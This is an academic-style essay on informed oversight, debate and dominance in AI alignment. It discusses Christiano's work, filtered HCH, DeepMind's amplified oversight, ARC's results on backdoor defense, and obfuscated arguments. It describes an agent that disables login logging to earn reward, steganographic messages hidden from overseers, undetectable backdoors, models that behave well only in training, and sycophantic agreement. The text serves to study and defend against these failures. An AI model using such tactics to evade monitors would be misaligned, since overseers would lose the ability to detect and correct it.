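Wolpert (2017) shows in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* that A and C can't each predict the other, even with unlimited computing power. He considers *inference devices*, which answer yes or no to whatever question we set them up with. One device can infer another if, for each question about the other's answer, we can set up the first so that it is guaranteed to be right. Two devices are *distinguishable* if setting up one never restricts how we can set up the other. Wolpert proves that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other.

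In his illustration, we ask Bob whether Alice will answer yes, and we ask Alice whether Bob will *not* answer yes. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right, however intelligent they are and whatever the laws of physics.

This rules out a contest in which the engineer and the adviser can each be certain of the other's answer. It doesn't rule out dominance, because Wolpert's devices have to be right every time, while the engineer may answer with a probability, as she did when she answered 0.5 against the 1 − p rule. The theorem also covers only distinguishable devices, and when A receives C as a hint, the choice of C partly determines how we set up A.

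More seriously, the adviser doesn't need to simulate the engineer in full. The argument that this would take too much computation assumes that there is no quicker way to find out what she will say. If she spends 3,000 hours on a review but always ends it by comparing the average attack time to a fixed number of years, anyone who knows this can work out her verdict in a minute.

His prediction doesn't have to be very accurate either. Suppose she answers 0.4 for half of his designs and 0.6 for the other half, and he guesses her answer correctly 70% of the time. He adds a backdoor whenever he guesses 0.4. Then 70% of the designs she rates 0.4 will have backdoors, but only 30% of those she rates 0.6, so she would do better to swap her two answers.

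A rough model has one disadvantage for him. Because he sometimes misjudges her answer, the chance of a backdoor no longer jumps as her answer passes 0.5. If his estimate of p is off by a random amount of up to 0.1 in either direction, that chance falls steadily from 1 when she answers 0.4 to 0 when she answers 0.6. She can then answer 0.5, which is the correct probability, or change how she reviews designs so that his model stops working.

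But she can do either only if she knows he is modeling her and knows what his model contains. Since the model takes little compute to run, an adviser who uses it belongs to the class she has to dominate. Dominating him involves no paradox, but she would need to discover the one fact he relies on, which is that she treats averages as minima.

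## The proposal that the reasoner must understand the manipulation

Suppose a colleague wants to protect the engineer from her adviser. He could warn her that the adviser is trying to influence her. He could tell her the facts the adviser relies on, namely that one attack in a thousand succeeds within an afternoon and that she tends to approve any design with a long average attack time. He could explain that the trick would work because she reads an average as if it were a minimum. Or he could drill her, without explaining anything, until the adviser's reports stopped distorting her ratings.

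People might say that a reasoner "understands the manipulation" if she knows that the computation is built to influence her, knows how it does so, or can resist it, but she could have one of these without the others. A shopper who knows that an advertiser wants to influence him may buy the product anyway, and someone who never looks at advertisements can resist them without knowing how they work.

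Epistemic dominance requires only part of this understanding. Because the definition covers every quantity, the engineer has to know that the adviser is trying to deceive her. He knows that he is, so a director who learned what he believes would be almost certain of it, and the engineer's estimate has to match the director's. The engineer must also know the facts he relies on, except any that he believes without good reason.

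The reasoner has to know why the trick works only if the adviser knows. He may have noticed only that she approved 36 of 40 insecure designs when the report opened with the average attack time, and 2 of 40 when it opened with the fastest attack. To dominate him, she must then allow for this pattern when she rates a design, but neither of them has to know what causes it.

The adviser's presentation also must not distort the engineer's estimate, because the definition tests what she answers. But she can't achieve this by ignoring him. If he truthfully mentions that someone has broken one of the ciphers in the design, the director would learn something from that, so the engineer has to learn it too. Her estimate should change exactly as much as his information justifies.

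She doesn't need all this to reject a bad design. An engineer who always worked out the fastest attack would reject the backdoored design even if she thought the adviser was honest. She still wouldn't dominate him, because he would know more than she did about his own intentions.

### Informed oversight

Christiano proposes a requirement for supervising an AI agent, which he calls *informed oversight*. The overseer must be able to figure out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is, but doesn't need knowledge that has no bearing on the decision. The overseer then rewards the action based on how good it seems. If the agent knows about a harmful consequence and the overseer doesn't, the agent can earn a high reward for an action it knows to be bad.

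In the plagiarism example that the Alignment Newsletter describes, the overseer lacks only the title of the book the agent copied from. Suppose there are ten million novels and the overseer can compare the agent's manuscript with one per second. A full search would take about 116 days. If the overseer can see which book the agent consulted, the comparison takes one second.

In Christiano's later, harder example, an agent defends a computer system, and its overseer sees everything the agent sees, down to the individual bits crossing the network. The overseer still learns very little, because a sequence of bits that will cause serious trouble can look just like a harmless one.

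The overseer wants protection from attacks, so it gives a high reward whenever it finds no sign of one. The agent therefore looks for actions that lead the overseer to find no sign of an attack. It can block the attackers, or it can disable whatever would have revealed them, perhaps by changing a setting so that the system stops recording logins from one address. The overseer sees the agent change the setting but doesn't know what the setting does. Christiano makes the same argument about an agent whose job is to acquire resources, which could convince its owner that he has resources when he doesn't.

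The overseer needs only the title of one book to expose the plagiarist, but more information alone won't expose the security agent. One option discussed on Arbital is to let the overseer see the agent's thought processes as well as its action. This would give the overseer all the information the agent has, but the overseer couldn't interpret it without understanding something about how the agent's mind is organized.

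### Why a more intelligent overseer can still fail

An overseer can be better than the agent at almost every task and still not know what one setting does. Christiano wants the overseer to be more capable in the stronger sense of knowing everything the agent knows. Intelligence helps an overseer find things out, but it still has to look in the right place, and the agent may have learned from experience where to look.

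The agent gets its knowledge from training, which repeatedly adjusts its parameters so that it chooses better actions. Reasoning well about the world helps it choose them, so training tends to produce an agent that reasons well. The overseer can study the same training data, but Christiano sees no guarantee that the overseer's explicit methods will find everything the agent learned. Suppose 40 records out of ten million show that a certain pair of settings stops the logging. The overseer might understand those records immediately if it examined them, but never have a reason to do so.

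In an online discussion of informed oversight, one commenter suggested that the overseer could give a low rating to any action it didn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. An agent that never took them would lose out to less cautious competitors. Making the overseer stronger might not solve this, because by the time it understood those actions, a stronger agent could be choosing others that work for more complicated reasons. Actions also don't divide neatly into those an overseer understands and those it doesn't, because the overseer foresees some consequences of almost any action and misses others.

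The commenter also suggested having the agent explain each action. Explanations would help if the agent were honest. But the overseer sometimes needs a hint to see why an action is bad, and a dishonest agent has no reason to give one. A rival agent could give the hint instead, which leads to the idea of debate. Christiano added that an agent may know something from complicated regularities in its training data, which a hint may not be enough to convey. Another participant described an agent that searches for a harmful plan with an ordinary-sounding explanation and then presents both.

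An informed overseer will probably use more computation than the agent. Christiano considers this acceptable if the overseer checks a small enough share of the agent's actions. Suppose the agent uses 1 unit of computation per action and the overseer uses 10 per check. If the agent takes 1,000 actions, the total is 1,500 units when the overseer checks 50 of them and 11,000 when it checks them all.

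### Knowing what a model knows

Checking an action would take far more effort if the overseer had to work out everything that happens inside the agent. As Christiano told Dai, the overseer needs to know only the facts the agent knows, and his linear regression example shows how much less that can be.

Suppose an inspector counts the cracks in four bridges with spans of 10, 20, 30 and 40 meters and finds 3, 5, 6 and 10 cracks. Linear regression looks for the straight line that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible, and here it gives

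cracks = 0.5 + 0.22 × span

This line predicts 2.7, 4.9, 7.1 and 9.3 cracks, so the squared errors add up to 1.8. If the inspector drew a line by eye, she might choose 1 + 0.2 × span, whose squared errors add up to 2.0. The program's line fits better than hers, but the program uses no information about bridges that she lacks. She has all four measurements, knows what the program minimizes, and can read the two numbers in its result. She doesn't have to follow the arithmetic that produced them.

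The program that recognizes dogs by a particular curve is different. Its user has all the pictures but may never have noticed the curve, so an overseer would have to learn that the program relies on it. The overseer wouldn't have to know how the search found that program. Similarly, the engineer needs to know about the backdoor and her own habit, but not how the adviser noticed the habit.

The line between knowing a fact and computing with it is less clear for larger models. A regression with 500 inputs might give one of them a large weight because of a relationship nobody had noticed. The user could read that weight in the output, but only if she thought to look. Christiano hasn't settled what "knows" means in such cases.

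Knowing what an agent knows is also different from knowing what it would do under other conditions. Christiano treats these as separate goals, although researchers discuss both as transparency or interpretability. In the case of the agent that behaves well until someone factors RSA-2048, an overseer could know what the agent knows and still miss the rule that will later make it misbehave.

To find such a rule, a second system could search for inputs on which the agent behaves unacceptably. But producing the relevant input would require factoring RSA-2048, which is far too difficult. The Alignment Newsletter describes letting the second system use a *pseudo-input* instead, a description such as "the agent sees that RSA-2048 has been factored". The description must not include the misbehavior, because no agent could pass a test that assumed it had killed everyone.

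Shah notes that in either case the overseer or the second system has to understand the agent, but the people in charge don't. Developers can make either one more powerful as the agent becomes more powerful. This makes the requirement easier to meet, but only if people have good reason to trust the overseer.

### A tree that checks its own work

HCH, the tree of people who consult copies of themselves, could serve as the overseer, but harmful reasoning might arise inside the tree too. Christiano's remedy is to apply the filter that takes the majority verdict of three checks, and he calls the result *filtered HCH*. The tree keeps a transcript of every question, subquestion and answer. In each check, a second tree looks for the best argument that something in the transcript is malicious, then decides whether that argument shows a real problem. If at least two checks find a real problem, the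 filter replaces the answer with a symbol that means "no answer".

The checking trees use the same filter on their own work. Each copy in an ordinary tree trusts the answers it receives, but a checker treats those answers as untrusted, so it can ask whether an answer is meant to mislead.

Suppose the engineer's tree has approved the adviser's design, but in one exchange in a million-line transcript, a copy asked for the fastest attack and received the average. A checker asked only whether the whole transcript looks sound could easily miss this. The best argument that the transcript is malicious would include that request and its answer, and the checker would then have to decide whether the difference between them matters.

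The filter depends on the premise that a malicious part of the computation "knows" why its attempt at manipulation could work. If the filter dominates everything that could run inside a smaller tree, it also knows why the attempt could work and can block it. The filter needs to identify what is wrong with the transcript, so a warning that someone is trying to influence the tree would not be enough. The premise doesn't cover a message that misleads people without anything in the computation knowing why.

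Even if the premise is true, the checkers themselves can go wrong. Suppose the original tree has a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming malicious, and a checker with ten times its budget has a chance p of failing, where p is 1 in 10,000. If the checks fail independently, the chance that at least two of the three fail and let a malicious transcript through is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p² = 3 in 100 million

The factor of 3 comes from the three ways to choose which two checks fail. Shah's estimate of k²ε² omits this factor, but that makes little difference to a rough calculation. Under the same assumption, the chance that the original tree both becomes malicious and gets past the filter is 3 in 10 trillion.

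Shah points out that a majority vote works well here because the question has a yes-or-no answer. If three trees each wrote a plan for a bridge, all three plans might be good but different, leaving no majority. But a filter can block good answers. If each check wrongly flagged 1 harmless transcript in 100, a majority would flag about 3 in 10,000, so a tree that used the filter 10,000 times would lose about three good answers on average.

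### When one input defeats every check

A message that misleads every copy of the person who reads it would make all three checks fail together. If one malicious transcript in a million contains such a message, the chance that a malicious transcript gets through rises from 3 in 100 million to about 103 in 100 million.

Testing the checks one at a time would hardly reveal the shared failures, because they raise a single check's failure rate only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.01 in 10,000. Adding more checks wouldn't help much. With five checks decided by majority, independent failures would let through only about 1 malicious transcript in 100 billion, but the shared failures would still let through 1 in a million.

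The one-in-a-million figure also depends on such messages turning up by chance. If the malicious computation has such a message, it can use it every time, and all three checks will always fail. The filter is supposed to prevent this by dominating the computation, so that it also has the information about what the message would do. But a checker may have to read the transcript to get that information, and reading the message misleads it.

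Shah tentatively suggests an answer. Because the people in the tree mean well, anything malicious has to be built out of their exchanges, and perhaps only a small part of the computation can be malicious. A small filtered tree could then inspect that part, and it would be too small for the malicious computation to run inside it.

This might work against a scheme that needs thousands of people, but it offers less protection against a weakness that each person has. The engineer's confusion of averages and minima can be stated in one sentence and affects a single copy of her, so even the smallest tree of engineers would contain it.

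*Universality and the “Filter”* (2021) presents the filter as a way to analyze the risks of powerful AI systems' outputs. In its main example, an HCH team with an excellent record of improving social welfare proposes turning everyone's skin blue, because this scores higher on the team's metrics than any of its earlier proposals. A human council approves the plan because of the team's record. The filter instead looks for the most useful ways to test whether the plan is a problem, using health data and literature that the team never considered, and then applies them.

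A commenter asked how this was better than telling the human overseers to be cautious. It could be better if the filter knows more than the council. But dominating the team would only give the filter the knowledge the team already has. The filter would need to know more than that to object that blue skin would destroy customs the team had never thought about.

### Google DeepMind's version

Google DeepMind made informed oversight part of its published plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI systems, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper's first author is Rohin Shah, who also summarized Christiano's posts.

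They count a system's behavior as misaligned if it causes harm for *intrinsic reasons* that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training process. It is enough if researchers could train a *probe*, a small program that reads the system's internal activity, to predict the factor, even if the system can't put it into words.

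In one of their examples, which resembles the engineer's case, an AI assistant evaluates an argument after the user has said whether he likes it, and its verdict agrees with the user's 80% of the time. A possible intrinsic reason is that part of the model infers what the user feels, and this inference influences the evaluation. An overseer who knew this would know which fact about the user had affected the answer.

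By contrast, an assistant might tell a joke about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral. The joke is in poor taste for an *extrinsic* reason, meaning a fact about the outside world, and Shah and colleagues classify it as a mistake. They say the same about a new chemical compound with destructive properties that the system didn't foresee. Informed oversight wouldn't catch either problem, just as the engineer could dominate her adviser and still miss a flaw that he didn't know about.

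According to Shah and colleagues, an overseer can rule out misalignment if it meets two conditions. The overseer must know everything the system "knew" when producing an output, and it must be right whenever it endorses an output. Christiano's definition of dominance combines these conditions, because it tests only the reasoner's final estimate. Separating them clarifies the engineer's problem, since reading all of the adviser's notes would help her meet only the first.

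The researchers pursue a more modest goal that they call *amplified oversight*. They want human feedback on a single output to be as good as it would be if the person understood all the system's reasons for it and could reflect for as long as necessary. Suppose an AI system writes a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it, but a second system could point to a flaw in a few lines, and a person could judge those lines quickly. Amplified oversight doesn't cover a system that behaves well in training but pursues a different goal in new situations. The researchers address that problem separately, by training the system on a wider range of cases.

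The experiments they review have mixed results on whether debate between AI systems can provide such oversight. Many hide a text from the judge, who sees only the short quotations that the debaters choose. In one such experiment, training the debaters improved the judge's accuracy by about 4%. Another study included tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. On those tasks, debate did not do significantly better than asking a weak AI judge directly.

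Hiding a text reproduces the plagiarism problem, in which the overseer lacks a fact it could easily understand, but not the security problem, in which the overseer has the data and can't interpret it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that future systems may also surpass their judges in reasoning and persuasiveness. They think informed oversight is possible in principle but don't know whether it will work in practice.

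They also acknowledge that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, and suggest modeling the biases and correcting for them automatically if this becomes a problem. For the engineer, the correction could be a program that replaces every average attack time in a report with the fastest one. But someone would have to discover her habit before writing that program, and the adviser found it only after reading ten years of her reviews.

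## Why that understanding may be out of reach

There are four reasons to think the engineer won't always find what the adviser finds, even though she can study her old reviews just as he did and has a larger budget. A computation may use an idea that the reasoner never considers, use a method that nobody can explain, contain something hidden that nobody can find, or produce a false argument whose error nobody can locate. Some of these problems disappear once the reasoner receives the computation itself as a hint. Others remain but mostly just increase the resources that dominance requires.

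### Knowledge that comes from thinking

Suppose on Monday the engineer knows everything the adviser knows and much more. The adviser spends the week looking for a way to break a cipher. There are a billion approaches, he tries 1,000 of them at random, and he happens to find the only one that works. The engineer has three times his budget and tries 3,000 at random. The chance that she tries the approach that worked for him is 3 in a million. On Friday she still knows more than he does about most things, but she no longer dominates him, because he can break the cipher and she doesn't know that anyone can.

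The argument needs only two premises, and both seem right. Thinking produces knowledge that nobody had beforehand, and a reasoner can't follow every line of thought that a smaller one might follow. Arbital's article on informed oversight makes the same point about an overseer who is smarter than the agent she supervises, since the agent may have thoughts she doesn't have while it chooses its action. In one example, the agent solves a Sudoku puzzle and submits part of the solution. The overseer wants to reward partial grids that belong to some full solution. She can find full solutions herself, but most of them don't match the agent's partial grid, so they don't show whether it can be completed.

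A hint removes most of the difficulty. If the engineer can read the adviser's notes, she can repeat his 1,000 attempts and still have 2,000 of her own left. If the overseer can see the agent's full grid, she can check it in a minute. So this argument rules out dominance only for a reasoner that has no hint and lacks the idealized version's perfect search, which would find the successful approach without one.

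The engineer could ask the adviser to explain himself, but he needs a reason to do it. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* discusses Christiano's suggestion to reward an agent for how good its action looks to the overseer plus how informative its explanation is. This can fail when a good explanation makes the action look worse. Suppose the engineer would rate the backdoored design 9 if she didn't know about the backdoor and 1 if she did, and that a full explanation earns a bonus of 5. The adviser gets 9 for hiding the backdoor and 6 for explaining it, so he hides it.

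Raising the bonus to 10 would change his mind, because he would then get 11 for explaining. But a sound design leaves him little to explain, so it might earn a rating of 9 and a bonus of only 1. That totals 10, so he does better by adding a backdoor and confessing to it. A comment beneath the Arbital article warns of this effect in a similar scheme, where an agent that picks its own actions will pick informative ones. The engineer therefore needs access to the adviser's work whether or not he cooperates, and she must be able to understand it.

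### Methods that nobody can explain

Christiano's program for forecasting the stock market shows how someone could see every step of a method and still not know why it works. The program uses a table with one row and one column for each of many yes-or-no propositions, such as "the market will rise today". The entry in row i and column j should be the probability that propositions i and j are both true, so the diagonal entries give the probabilities of single propositions.

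The program requires the table to follow some of the rules that real probabilities follow. For example, if propositions i and j together imply k, then the entry for i and j can't exceed the entry for i and k. The table must also be positive semidefinite, meaning no weighted sum of the X's can have a negative expected square. Among the tables that follow these rules, the program picks the one with the largest determinant, a number calculated from its entries. It then takes its forecast from that table's diagonal.

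A very small case shows what the recipe does. Suppose there are three propositions, one of them always true, and the program knows only that the market will rise if interest rates fall. With p for the probability that the market rises and q for the probability that rates fall, the table is:

| | Always true | Market rises | Rates fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always true** | 1 | p | q |
| **Market rises** | p | p | q |
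| **Rates fall** | q | q | q |

Its determinant is

q × (p − q) × (1 − p)

This product is largest when q is 1/3 and p is 2/3, so the program gives the market a two-thirds chance of rising. We can see why in this case, because the three factors are the probabilities of the three possible outcomes (rates fall and the market rises, the market rises anyway, or neither happens), and the recipe makes them equal. With thousands of propositions and rules, there may be no explanation this simple, though the forecasts might still be good.

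Christiano chose this recipe because he can give a kind of argument that its tables should tend to be accurate. But in *Towards formalizing universality* he doubts that a universal reasoner could make use of the argument, for three reasons:

1. Finding the argument is a further problem on top of finding the recipe, and it might be much harder.
2. A version that people can follow may be much longer than the recipe, so that even a debate between perfect debaters would have to grow.
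3. Some good methods probably have no clean argument in their favor.

A hint doesn't help with any of these problems, because the engineer could have the whole recipe in front of her and still face them. Perfect search would solve the first but not the other two.

Christiano replies that the reasoner doesn't need the argument, because past forecasts can show that the recipe works. The reasoner must still find out which proposition each row stands for, and Christiano hopes this search won't be much harder than the one that found the recipe. That is a lot to hope for, since there are about 3.6 million ways to match ten rows to ten propositions and about 2.4 billion billion ways to match twenty. But known facts rule out many of these at once, since no sensible interpretation makes "it is raining" and "the street is dry" both nearly certain.

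The reply still depends on every good method having an interpretation simple enough to find. This may be true, but nobody has shown it. If a method had no such interpretation, it would also be unclear whether the reasoner had failed. We could attribute beliefs to the table only through an ascription that did a lot of computation itself, and Christiano wouldn't count that as reasonable.

An adversary can deliberately make the interpretation hard to find. Suppose the adviser computes a table with twenty rows, quickly shuffles them, and gives the engineer the result without a key to identify the rows. Only he can then read the table, and the facts she knows may not narrow the possibilities enough. Christiano's hope makes sense for a program found by searching for good predictions, because whatever explains many facts about the world must already contain part of the link between its rows and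 those facts. The adviser has no such reason to include the link in what he gives her.

But she has to dominate the adviser, and the list is part of what he knows. If her hint covers his work as well as his table, she has the list. So the lack of an explanation doesn't refute dominance for a reasoner with a hint, because the definition requires only the method's conclusions. But the lack of an explanation does make it doubtful that the extra computation will be small, since no one knows how long the search for an interpretation would take.

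### Things that are easier to hide than to find

Another example in the Arbital article concerns an agent that produces pictures of cats. The overseer wants pictures without *steganographic* messages, which are messages hidden in the fine detail of an image. She can't tell which pictures contain them, so she can't reward clean pictures without rewarding those with hidden messages equally.

This is worse than the Sudoku case, where, as a comment on the article points out, an agent with a good partial grid can justify it by showing the rest. There is no short proof that a picture has no hidden message. Revealing a message and how to read it would prove that the picture has one, but an agent that put the message there won't volunteer that. The article mentions one partial fix for a similar problem with strings of digits, rewarding the agent for choosing its output in a provably random way, but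 expresses doubt that this would work for very different problems.

A transcript of how the agent made the picture would show the agent adding the message. The problem is harder when the hint is a finished program, because its code may not reveal what it does. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some programs contain hidden behavior that no efficient inspection can detect, even when the inspector has the full code and the input that triggers the behavior.

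*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (2024), studies how much a defender can still achieve in a game against an attacker. The attacker picks an honest function, f, and a distribution of inputs. A randomly selected input then becomes the *trigger*. The attacker makes a second function, f*, that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives, with equal probability, either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger. It sees the function's complete description and must work out which function it has.

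If the defender has unlimited computing time, the answer depends on how varied the functions are. The *VC dimension* of a class of functions, d, is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of answers. Rules of the form "flag every design longer than so many pages" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule flags the shorter of two designs and passes the longer. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender wins with probability

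max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d × ε))

where Θ means "in proportion to". So the defender does well when ε is much smaller than 1/d, and it can always get one half by guessing.

The defender wins by predicting what a normal function would output on the suspicious input and comparing that with the actual output. It bases the prediction on the function's outputs on a random sample of inputs. Since f* nearly always agrees with f, a sample that isn't too large will usually miss the few inputs where they differ. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes the majority result. If d is 100 and ε is one in a million, each sample can contain about 200,000 inputs, and by the bound in the proof the defender fails about 0.15% of the time. If ε is one in a thousand, each sample can contain only about 200 inputs, and the same bound gives no guarantee.

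In general this strategy takes exponential time, which no real overseer has. But Christiano and colleagues show that if a program can efficiently learn a class of functions, a program can also efficiently defend it. The reverse isn't true, because when programs can consult a shared random function, they can efficiently defend some classes that they can't efficiently learn. For the class of all circuits of moderate size, which includes the undetectable programs, an efficient defender can do hardly better than chance.

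Defense can be much easier than learning, and decision trees are an example. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an answer. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 end points and the inputs are random strings of zeros and ones. The chance of reaching any end point that lies 30 or more questions deep is at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million. Suppose also that the attacker's tree differs from the honest one on at most 1 in 2⁶⁰ inputs. If the trigger passes through a questions in the honest tree and b questions in the attacker's, then at least 1 in 2^(a + b) inputs reach the same two end points, and the trees disagree on all of them. So a + b must be at least 60. The trigger is random, so a is almost certainly below 30, and b must then be above 30. The defender only has to count the questions an input passes through and reject it if there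 are 30 or more.

These defenses don't help the engineer much, because they all assume that the trigger is random. Without that assumption, the attacker could start with a function that already has a backdoor and "insert" one by removing it, and the defender couldn't tell the two functions apart. The adviser's choice of hiding place wasn't random, since he knew where she wouldn't look. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their comparison with an AI system that cooperates in training and misbehaves when it notices that training is over, since nothing makes the occasion for its misbehavior random.

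They also see hope in the fact that someone who oversees an AI system may have the whole training process and all the data, which could be enough even if the finished system is impossible to read. In their own proof about circuits, a defender who knew one secret used to make the function could easily recognize the trigger. So the result refutes dominance for a reasoner with realistic computing time whose only hint is the finished program. It leaves open whether the reasoner could dominate the process that made the program, and it doesn't rule out removing hidden behavior without finding it.

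### Arguments with an error nobody can locate

A reasoner can also know that an argument is wrong and still lose the debate. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human judges and debaters. They fixed several problems with the rules, but a dishonest debater could still often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

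Suppose, for example, that x is the product of two very large primes. A quick test can establish that x isn't prime, but no one knows a quick way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime. He divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. His opponent knows that exactly one of those ten claims is false, but she can't tell which, so she has to guess which range to challenge. He then divides that range into ten, and so on. After six rounds, the chance that she has picked the false claim every time is one in a million. If she misses it even once, the judge ends up looking at a true claim and sides with the dishonest debater.

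The dishonest debater doesn't know where the error is either, and he doesn't need to. His argument works because spreading an error over many steps takes far less effort than finding it again, and because the judge sees only one path through the steps.

In this example the honest debater could defend herself by showing the judge the quick test, but in other cases she may have no such defense. Barnes and Christiano's working hypothesis is that there are broadly two ways to know things, reasoning step by step and generalizing from data. Someone who has seen many bad security designs may be right that a new one is bad but have only her experience to support that judgment. Barnes and Christiano were looking for a procedure that would let people learn anything a model knows from a manageable number of human judgments, and knowledge of this kind looked like a possible limit on both debate and iterated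 amplification.

They describe the limit as quantitative, so its effect on dominance depends on how much computing power the honest debater has. A debater with unlimited computing power could factor x and go straight to the false claim, so the problem doesn't arise in the idealized version of universality. It arises when the honest side has about as much computing power as the dishonest one.

One reply is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a person can judge. This avoids the problem, but it gives up the main attraction of debate, which is that the judge has to look at only a small part. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep that attraction by changing what the honest side has to do. Their protocol has a *prover*, who defends an answer, and an *estimator*, who never has to find an error:

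1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states how likely the claim is to be true.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They split that subclaim in the same way, and a person judges the claim at the bottom.

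At each level, the protocol draws one combination of answers at random from the estimator's probabilities. It works out what those answers would imply about the claim one level up and compares this with the probability the estimator gave that claim earlier. The prover gains if the earlier probability was wrong in the direction he named and loses if it was wrong in the other. At the lowest level, the person's judgment replaces the random draw.

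In the prime number example, the estimator can say that x is certainly not prime, that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, and that each range is equally likely to contain it. She therefore gives each of the prover's ten claims a probability of 0.9. He has to pick one and bet against her figure. If he bets that 0.9 is too low, he gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average he gains nothing, because he has no better idea than she does where the factor is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the estimator to a programmer reviewing code, who may not be able to find the bug but can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests.

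The protocol creates a new difficulty for an honest prover, because a dishonest estimator can slightly lower the probability of every step, and in a long argument these changes add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be *ρ-stable*, which means that if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of coming out wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance. Suppose a claim stands as long as at least three of its four pieces of evidence hold up, and all four do. Two would have to fail to overturn it, so if each has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing the claim is at most 2%, and ρ is 2. In a proof with 100 steps that are all necessary, a 1% chance of failure at each step could overturn the conclusion every time, so ρ is 100.

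Their main theorem covers yes-or-no questions whose correct answer always has a proof that one could check step by step with the help of human judgment. The debate has d rounds, and each claim splits into q subclaims. The theorem has two parts:

- If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is ρ-stable, an honest prover can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful the estimator is.
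- For any prover, there is an estimator not much larger than he is who holds his average payoff to at most Pr(correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η, where Pr(correct) is how often his answers are right and η is as small as one likes.

If ρ is 2 and d is 3, an honest prover gets at least 1/16, or 0.0625. A prover who gives the right answer 80% of the time gets at most 0.05 plus η. If η is 0.005, that is at most 0.055, so the prover does better by telling the truth. An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and a July 2026 version corrects it.

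"Not much larger" has a technical meaning here. The estimator's size grows in proportion to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²

where n is the length of the question. In the example above, with four subclaims per round and a question of 1,000 bits, this comes to about six trillion, and at each step the estimator may have to consult the prover. The formula is an upper limit, and a much smaller estimator might do. But Christiano wanted a reasoner to need only some constant multiple of the computation's resources, and this result doesn't come close to showing that. The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The procedure it uses to build one needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find the estimator some other way.

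The protocol can also block good arguments. If the only good argument for a true claim is unstable, as with many mathematical proofs, the estimator can defeat it, and the judge misses information the prover has. Such a debate would resist false arguments but wouldn't dominate a computation that had the good argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical claims to a program that checks formal proofs and using their protocol for the rest.

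The last round is the weak point for the engineer, because she still judges it and her habit still misleads her. An honest estimator can then lose for being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human judgment among the problems they haven't solved. Their guarantee also concerns average payoffs over many questions, so a prover can still win a rare case that matters a great deal.

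Still, obfuscated arguments don't refute dominance itself. A reasoner has to locate an error only if the computation has information about where it is. When neither has that information, the reasoner need only conclude that the argument is probably wrong, as the estimator does. Obfuscated arguments count against reasoners that can reject a conclusion only by finding a faulty step, and they cast doubt on whether other reasoners can be computationally efficient.

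### Explanations that fall short of proof

If a reasoner can judge an argument without finding the error, perhaps it can also explain a program without proving anything about it. It would start with a rough estimate of what the program does and improve it whenever someone points out a relevant fact. For example, in the formula "(a or b) and (a or c)", where a, b and c are each true half the time, each part in brackets is true with probability 3/4. If we treat the two parts as independent, we estimate that the formula is true with probability 9/16, or about 0.56. This estimate is useful, but it leaves out the fact that both parts contain a, so they tend to be true together. When someone points this out, we can raise the estimate to 5/8, or about 0.63, which is exactly right.

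*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) studies how to form reasonable beliefs when limits on computing, information or communication make perfect ones impossible. One chapter covers what Neyman calls deductive circuit estimation, which includes estimating how often logical formulas come out true. The chapter draws an analogy between making such estimates and checking formal proofs, and applies the approach to finding anomalies in the inner workings of neural networks.

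This looks most promising as a reply to the worry that good methods may have no clean explanation. A heuristic explanation could be as long and messy as the program itself, and a reasoner with a few times the program's computing budget could still handle it. People couldn't follow the explanation, but the reasoner might be able to use it to tell when the program was working in an unusual way. The decision-tree defense similarly detects when an input has taken a strange path, without analyzing what the whole tree does. Christiano and colleagues call such defenses *mechanistic*. They expect that a defense able to detect how a system concludes it is in training would carry over well to systems that behave well only during training.

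There are few examples so far. One obvious way to protect a logical formula, raising an alarm when any of its parts receives a rare combination of inputs, fails. Thomas Read found a formula that gives the wrong answer on exactly one input, but every combination that any of its parts can receive occurs on at least one in eight random inputs, so the trigger raises no alarm. Rewriting the formula in a simpler but equivalent form makes the rare event visible again, so a better method might rewrite first. Given the cryptographic result, no method of this kind could work efficiently on every finished program, but one that built its explanation during training might have the information it needed.

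A heuristic explanation also gives an estimate only for the quantity someone asks about. Because of her habit, the engineer would ask for the average. If she instead asked for the chance that an attack on the adviser's design would succeed within an afternoon, a good estimate would be one in a thousand, and she could reject the design without ever learning about her habit.

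## Manipulation found by trial and error

Christiano's argument that dominance protects a reasoner assumes that C has beliefs about why its trick should work. The engineer's adviser had such beliefs because he had read her old reviews. But suppose he never read them, and instead wrote a program that makes random changes to a report, submits each version for her rating, and keeps the version she rates highest. The program may settle on a report that opens with the average attack time, although he doesn't know that she confuses averages with minima and the program doesn't represent that fact. So there is no belief about her habit for her to match.

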